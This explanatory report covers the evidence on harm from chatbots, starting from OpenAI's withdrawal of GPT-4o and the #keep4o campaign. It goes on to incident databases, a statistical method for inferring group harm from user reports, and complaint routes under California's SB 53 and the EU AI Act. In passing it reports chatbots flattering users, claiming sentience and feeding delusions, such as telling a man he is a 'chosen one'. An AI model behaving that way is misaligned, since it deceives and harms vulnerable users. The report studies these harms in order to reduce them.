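Survey answers don't reliably separate people a chatbot harms from people it helps. If Duchesne and Xu had surveyed James, the Human Line Project member, while he was still trying to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, he would probably have called the chatbot essential and its removal a catastrophe. Other people who give the same answers may be healthy and right about what helps them.

### How many people are on each side

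Nobody knows whether GPT-4o helped more people than it harmed. The Human Line Project's 414 cases and the survey's 645 respondents would look much the same if GPT-4o had helped 100 people for each one it harmed, or harmed 100 for each one it helped.

OpenAI's percentages don't settle the question either. Its estimate for psychosis and mania has no comparison group and covers all of ChatGPT's models, not just GPT-4o. Many of the roughly 800,000 people who chose GPT-4o each day may have switched to another model without much trouble.

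OpenAI could have tested whether losing GPT-4o does more harm than using it by removing the model from a random half of its remaining users in February and from the other half in May. The people who lost it first should have had more crises during those three months if losing it does more harm, and fewer if using it does. Suppose each half had 400,000 people and one in 1,000 would normally have a crisis in that time. Each half would have about 400 crises, and chance would rarely produce a difference of 80.

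The total would not be enough, though, because the two halves would look the same if the removal prevented 50 crises and caused 50 others. OpenAI would need separate results for disabled users, people with a history of psychosis and people who talked to the chatbot for hours a day. It would also need hospital records or follow-up interviews, because its logs don't show what happens to people after they stop using ChatGPT.

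A regulator would also want to know whether the features people miss are the ones that cause the harm. OpenAI might be able to keep GPT-4o's warmth and predictability while removing its flattery and claims of sentience, which would make the two groups' demands more compatible than they seem. OpenAI says its newer models already offer the warmth, but in the follow-up survey, 86% of 110 respondents said the company's claims of improvement were not accurate. A blind test, in which people used each model without knowing which it was, would show how much of the difference they could detect.

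### What longer notice would settle

Longer notice would mostly have helped people who used GPT-4o for work, by giving them time to save their conversations, try other models and finish projects. It would also have avoided the complaint about Altman's broken promise. In November 2025 OpenAI gave developers about three months' warning that it would withdraw one version of GPT-4o, so it is hard to see why ChatGPT users got 15 days.

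Advance notice of a removal helps users prepare only if they believe it. Users had six months between the two removals, but Altman's statement in October gave them a reason not to prepare. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people's reactions to losing an AI companion depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was reversible. OpenAI had reversed the first removal within days, so users had good reason to think protesting would work again.

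Most campaigners wanted more than notice. Wu found that in 42% of posts that made a demand, users wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained, compared with only 12% in which they asked for a fairer transition. In the survey, 90% of current users wanted a binding commitment to keep the model permanently.

The campaign has proposed a paid legacy tier with a daily usage limit. This would preserve choice and help cover the cost, and the campaign says Anthropic already keeps an old model, Claude Opus 3, for paying users. But the people most willing to pay would include those who depend on GPT-4o most, and even the lower suggested limit, 50,000 tokens (word fragments), allows roughly 37,000 words a day. Publishing the model's weights would meet the demand for permanent access, but OpenAI could then never withdraw the model or monitor its effects on users.

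A long notice period also keeps a possibly harmful product in use. Suppose GPT-4o causes one serious crisis a month for every 100,000 users. Keeping it available to 800,000 users for six more months would then cause about 48 more crises. If removing it abruptly causes a crisis for one user in 10,000, the removal would cause 80 crises, though a slower withdrawal might prevent some of them. OpenAI hasn't published either rate and may not know them.

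## Turning users' reports into evidence about AI systems

Several groups of researchers have proposed a public reporting system, which could take complaints from members of both the Human Line Project and #keep4o on the same form, all year round. Reports alone couldn't show how often a chatbot makes people ill, but a well-designed system could show which complaints deserve a controlled study, perhaps sooner than a newspaper or a lawsuit would.

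### Catalogues of news stories

The best-known collections of AI harms consist mostly of news reports. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that uses software to scan the world's news. Both cover every kind of AI system, from chatbots to police cameras. They are useful for finding out what has gone wrong, but they mostly miss harms that no journalist wrote about.

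Driverless cars allow a rare check on such catalogues, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The database never recorded more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for news reports that arrived months late hardly raised the correlation.

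The two sources differ partly because they count different things. A company must report a scraped bumper to the state, but the news rarely covers one. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to treat a rise in a catalogue of news reports as a rise in harm.

The mileage figures matter just as much, because without them nobody could have checked whether the rate of incidents per mile was changing. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the catalogue stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though the fall could be due to chance.

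Abraham and colleagues suggest treating AI incidents as health agencies treat a poorly measured epidemic. Analysts would correct the counts for late reports, growing use and publicity. A panel of experts would then place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", each with its own suggested responses, from closer monitoring to compulsory audits. This is a sensible way to act on bad data, but there is little evidence yet that panels would get the phases right. For driverless cars, the researchers made the judgements themselves, after analysing state records. For deepfakes, they had no measure of use comparable to mileage, so they estimated use of the tools from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects. Chatbot companies have far better usage figures for their own products.

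### Reports about one system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a different kind of database, in which every report concerns one specific system and comes from someone the system affected or someone close to them. The database's operator looks for patterns as reports arrive and acts if certain ones appear. For example, a woman might report that ChatGPT has spent two weeks telling her partner he is a "chosen one". One such report proves little, but 200 in the two weeks after an update would give OpenAI good reason to withdraw the update and investigate.

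Who runs the database matters a lot. A company knows when it changed its model and can fix the fault, but it can keep the results to itself. A customer such as a hospital can collect its own staff's complaints. In one project, clinicians reported mistakes by an AI tool that writes up medical appointments, so the hospital could warn staff and press the supplier. A charity or government agency is more independent, but charities run out of money, and neither can see much beyond the reports or change the product. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that users outside the English-speaking world fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

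Existing systems tend to serve either the individual or the public. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but the process focuses on settling complaints one by one. Officials use VAERS, the American vaccine database, to look for unusual numbers of reports about a vaccine, but filing a report doesn't get anyone a ruling on their own case. Many people harmed by chatbots want an answer and an investigation, so a system for AI should probably provide both.

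Social media already does some of this job, but does it badly. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025 after users complained about it on Twitter, where its flattery made for funny posts. Stories of delusions appeared on Reddit around the same time but had no such quick effect. The problem was harder to fix, and a long account of a husband's breakdown is less likely to go viral than a screenshot.

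### Four design choices

Governor Newsom of California commissioned a study of AI policy from academics in 2024. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list four things that the designers of a reporting system must decide:

- **Which events to report.** The system might cover only deaths and serious injuries, or anything a user considers harmful.
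- **What information to collect.** For a chatbot, this should include the date, the model and the relevant part of the conversation.
- **Who must report and who may.** Governments usually compel companies and merely invite the public.
- **Who receives the reports.** They might go to a regulator, to other companies or to the public, in full or as totals.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They also recommend starting with a short list of harms and expanding it later, because overly broad criteria have made useful reports hard to find in other fields. A short list suits companies, which need to know exactly what the law requires. But it would be better to let users report anything and sort the reports afterwards, because their reports are most valuable when they describe something nobody expected. For example, an official drawing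 up a short list in 2023 would probably not have included users coming to believe they had discovered new physics.

Reviewing reports can be expensive, though. By one estimate, the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing compulsory reports of cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits of that system probably far exceed the cost. Underreporting is another problem, even where the law requires reports, as it does for some vaccine reactions. To encourage reporting in aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, so a pilot can admit a mistake to someone other than the agency that could punish it.

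### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

Suppose a reporting system existed and people under 25 sent many of the reports. They might suffer more harm, or they might just make up a large share of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) offers a way to tell these explanations apart without knowing how many people were harmed.

1. Find the group's share of users. Say that under-25s make up 10%.
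2. Find its share of reports, say 17.5%. Dividing this by 10% gives the group's over-representation, β, which is 1.75.
3. Decide how much more readily the group might report than average. For any set of people, divide the number of reports they send by the number of harms they suffer. The group's figure divided by the figure for all users must be no more than some limit, b. Say that b is 1.25.
4. Divide β by b. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is at least β/b. Here that is 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so under-25s suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

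Reports per user equal harms per user multiplied by reports per harm. If under-25s send 1.75 times the average number of reports per user, and at most 1.25 times the average number per harm, they must suffer at least 1.4 times the average number of harms per user (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

Choosing b is the difficult part, because b can't be estimated from the reports alone. A group that suffers twice the harm looks the same in the data as a group that reports twice as readily. Whoever runs the database has to estimate b from other evidence or assume a value.

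The 17.5% could also be luck, especially early on. An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm, because each test adds another chance of error. The method therefore uses tests designed for repeated checking. In one of them, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. If the group's true share is no more than the threshold, the bet is fair at best, so the stake should not grow on average.

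For example, with a threshold of 17.5% and a suitable bet size, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.33, and every other report multiplies it by 0.93. If exactly 17.5% of reports come from the group, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If the true share is higher, the stake tends to grow. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the system raises an alarm when a group's stake reaches 290 times its starting value.

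Dai and colleagues also give a formula for the proportion of a group that suffered harm. The formula requires assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed members report, compared with the average rate for all users. Suppose the group's over-representation is 1.5, unharmed members report at the average rate, and harmed members report at twice that rate. Then (1.5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.5, so at least half the group suffered harm.

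### What a campaign does to the calculation

Organizing can easily ruin this inference. If a campaign leads under-25s to send three times as many reports per harm as the average user, b is 3. The same over-representation of 1.75 then gives a relative risk of at least 1.75/3, or about 0.58. The reports would no longer show any excess harm among under-25s, but they wouldn't show that under-25s are safer than other users.

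The bigger danger is that whoever runs the database doesn't know about the campaign. Suppose that all users suffer harm at the same rate, and under-25s send 100 of 1,000 reports, in line with their 10% share of users. A campaign then triples their reports to 300, or 25% of the new total of 1,200, so they are now over-represented by a factor of 2.5. An analyst who still assumes that b is 1.25 will conclude that under-25s suffer harm at no less than twice the average rate, when their rate is in fact average.

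Here b should be 2.5, not 3, because the campaign also raised the average that b is measured against. With b at 2.5, the formula correctly gives a minimum relative risk of 1.

A campaign makes real excess harm harder to detect, but not impossible. If b is 3, under-25s would have to send 42% of all reports to support the original conclusion that they suffer 40% more harm. The Essure women faced a similar problem when lawsuits and publicity increased the number of injury reports.

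The method has other limits that matter for chatbots. It compares groups of users with the average user, so it can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. It also can't test members of a support group, since people join because they believe they were harmed. It could test people who use a chatbot for over four hours a day, if the company disclosed how many there were. But a higher rate of harm among these users wouldn't show that heavy use caused it.

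### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. Dai and colleagues took VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived and divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. With a threshold of twice the group's share of vaccinated people, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

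This is impressive because the first analyses to identify young men as the main group at risk came later. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. An official in early 2021 would have had to choose it from many possible side effects, probably because doctors had described individual cases. The researchers also had to estimate the group sizes, because the vaccination records gave age and sex separately.

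The mortgage test was harder. The researchers had to simulate the complaints, which they based on about 183,000 applications to three large American lenders in 2019. They counted it as a harm when a lender refused someone whose debts were low compared with their income. They then divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about who would complain:

| Who complains | Reports before first alarm (threshold 1.2) | Reports before first alarm (threshold 1.8) | True relative risk of the group flagged (threshold 1.8) |
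|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

These figures are averages for the betting test over 100 random orders of the reports. The groups it flagged did suffer more than average, even when most complaints came from people the lender had more reason to refuse. But a stricter threshold needed many more reports, perhaps more than a small charity could collect. A quicker test did badly in one setting, where the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

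The mortgage test also shows how cautious the β/b formula can be. When people with poor finances complained most, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, even without an organized campaign. An analyst who knew this and set b at 2.7 would have calculated a minimum relative risk of 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, for groups whose true risk averaged 1.76. So a weak result from the formula does not prove safety. The researchers did not test the method on an organized campaign, which would be a useful next step.

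### Making organized reports more useful

The simplest improvement is to ask people how they heard about the reporting system. In the example above, suppose 200 of the 300 reports from under-25s came from people who named the campaign. Without those 200, under-25s account for 100 of 1,000 reports, which matches their share of users. Some of the 200 might have reported anyway, and leaving them all out could hide real harm, so it would be best to publish the result both with and without them. If under-25s are over-represented in both results, the campaign is a much less likely explanation.

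Companies would also need to publish user numbers broken down by age, model and hours of use, because the method needs each group's share. Companies don't always know their users' ages, but they do know which model people used and for how long. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes a study of Reddit posts, which found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Researchers could have noticed the increase almost immediately, but without these numbers they couldn't tell how many users it involved or whether the model was the reason.

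Conversation logs, like those that support-group members gave to the Stanford researchers, would make individual reports more reliable. A user can edit a screenshot, so the company should confirm that the log is genuine and say which model produced the responses. The reporting system should also keep the earlier part of the conversation, to help reviewers tell whether the user coaxed the chatbot into saying something outrageous for fun, as people sometimes do.

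As with Essure, one injury could produce several reports if the person complains to the company, a support group and a lawyer. The first organization to receive a complaint could issue a case number for the others to use. This would be harder with anonymous reports, because the organizations would still need some way to tell when two reports came from the same person.

Finally, an alarm should lead to a controlled study, such as a randomized comparison of an update with the previous version. Whoever runs the database should agree with the company in advance on what will trigger such a study. Otherwise the company can always say it needs more reports.

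### False reports and privacy

A reporting system that anyone can use is easy to abuse. A competitor, a prankster or someone with a financial interest in a lawsuit could invent complaints, and AI makes fake complaints quick to write. In the example with 1,000 reports, 100 fake ones from supposed under-25s would raise that age group's share of the reports from 10% to about 18%. Supporters of a product could also send fake complaints about the model that replaced it.

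Requiring a verified conversation log would stop most fabricated reports, but it would also exclude people who deleted their conversations and relatives who can't open a dead person's account. It would be better to accept reports without logs and analyse them separately. Paying people for reports seems risky because it gives them a reason to make things up.

Logs also create a privacy problem. Someone who reports a chatbot's dangerous advice may hand over months of private conversations about their health, marriage and colleagues, and the colleagues never agreed to this. A reporting system could let people submit only the relevant part at first, and investigators could ask for the rest if they need it. The system should store names separately from conversations, and people should be told who will see both. Support groups that collect logs need to be especially careful, because a company fighting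 a lawsuit may demand their files.

### What California's SB 53 provides

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) set up a reporting system in 2025 for "critical safety incidents". Companies that train the largest AI models must report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center web page.

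However, the definition of a critical safety incident excludes almost everything that harmed-user communities complain about. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even 60 suicides after separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident. The definition also covers a death or injury from "loss of control" of a model, a term the Act does not define. A bereaved family could argue that this describes a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but the rest of the Act suggests that legislators meant something else. The definition is narrow even for the dangers that worried legislators. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue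 AI hacks* that it did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI.

People who report an incident have no right to a reply. The office must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so nobody can use it to find out how many people complained about a particular chatbot. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary covering only the incidents it has reviewed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

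California's rules may change. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that the state still has to decide how to sort incident reports and make sure it receives enough information about serious ones. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations. His office announced next steps in November. The complaint system for companion chatbots, which the state's attorney general must set up by January 2028, looks more promising for individual users than SB 53 does.

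### What the EU AI Act provides

The European Union's AI Act gives users a stronger but still limited position. Under Article 85 of the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the Act may complain to the authority that polices AI products in their country. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The article doesn't require a decision or even a reply, although a country's procedures might.

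Article 86 gives people the right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role when an organization uses it to help make a decision that significantly affects them, such as rejecting their job application. This right doesn't help someone who became delusional while talking to a chatbot, because no organization made a decision about them.

| Route | Who can use it | What must happen | Right to an answer? |
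|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reporting page | Anyone | Nothing; the state may review the report | No |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act | The authority takes the complaint into account | Not in the article itself |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions made with high-risk AI | The organization that made the decision explains it | Yes, an explanation |

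Providers of high-risk systems also have to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. But amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main rules for those systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so Articles 73 and 86 may be of little practical use until then. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, but its maker may still have to report serious incidents under Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

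The amendments also changed who supervises chatbots. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the EU's AI Office now oversees many AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model, as well as AI systems that are part of very large online platforms. That probably includes ChatGPT, so a complaint about it may go to the AI Office. The Act gives companies that build products on general-purpose models, but not users, a separate right to complain about the makers of those models.

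### What a community could do now

A European support group could use Article 85 of the EU AI Act better than most of its members could alone. A complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, so saying that a chatbot ruined someone's marriage is unlikely to be enough. The group could help members match their logs to specific rules, such as the ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, or the requirement to tell people they are talking to AI. It could then submit similar complaints together and ask the authority to investigate the product.

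Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate the system, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to fix or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. Well-documented complaints could give the authority sufficient reason to begin an evaluation. A group that submits complaints should say how it found its members, because an official who later discovers a recruitment drive may distrust the genuine cases too.

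In California, a group could still report deaths through the SB 53 page but should expect little from it. It would probably achieve more by asking the agencies to cover injuries to individuals in the regulations they are now drafting, and asking the attorney general to publish complaint totals for each chatbot. The Office of Emergency Services could also say in its yearly summary how many public reports it received and how many it never reviewed.

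A community can also start its own database before any government acts. It could use one form, issue case numbers and record how each person found the group. It could ask members for permission to contact them again, so that researchers can follow up with them when there is funding for a proper study.
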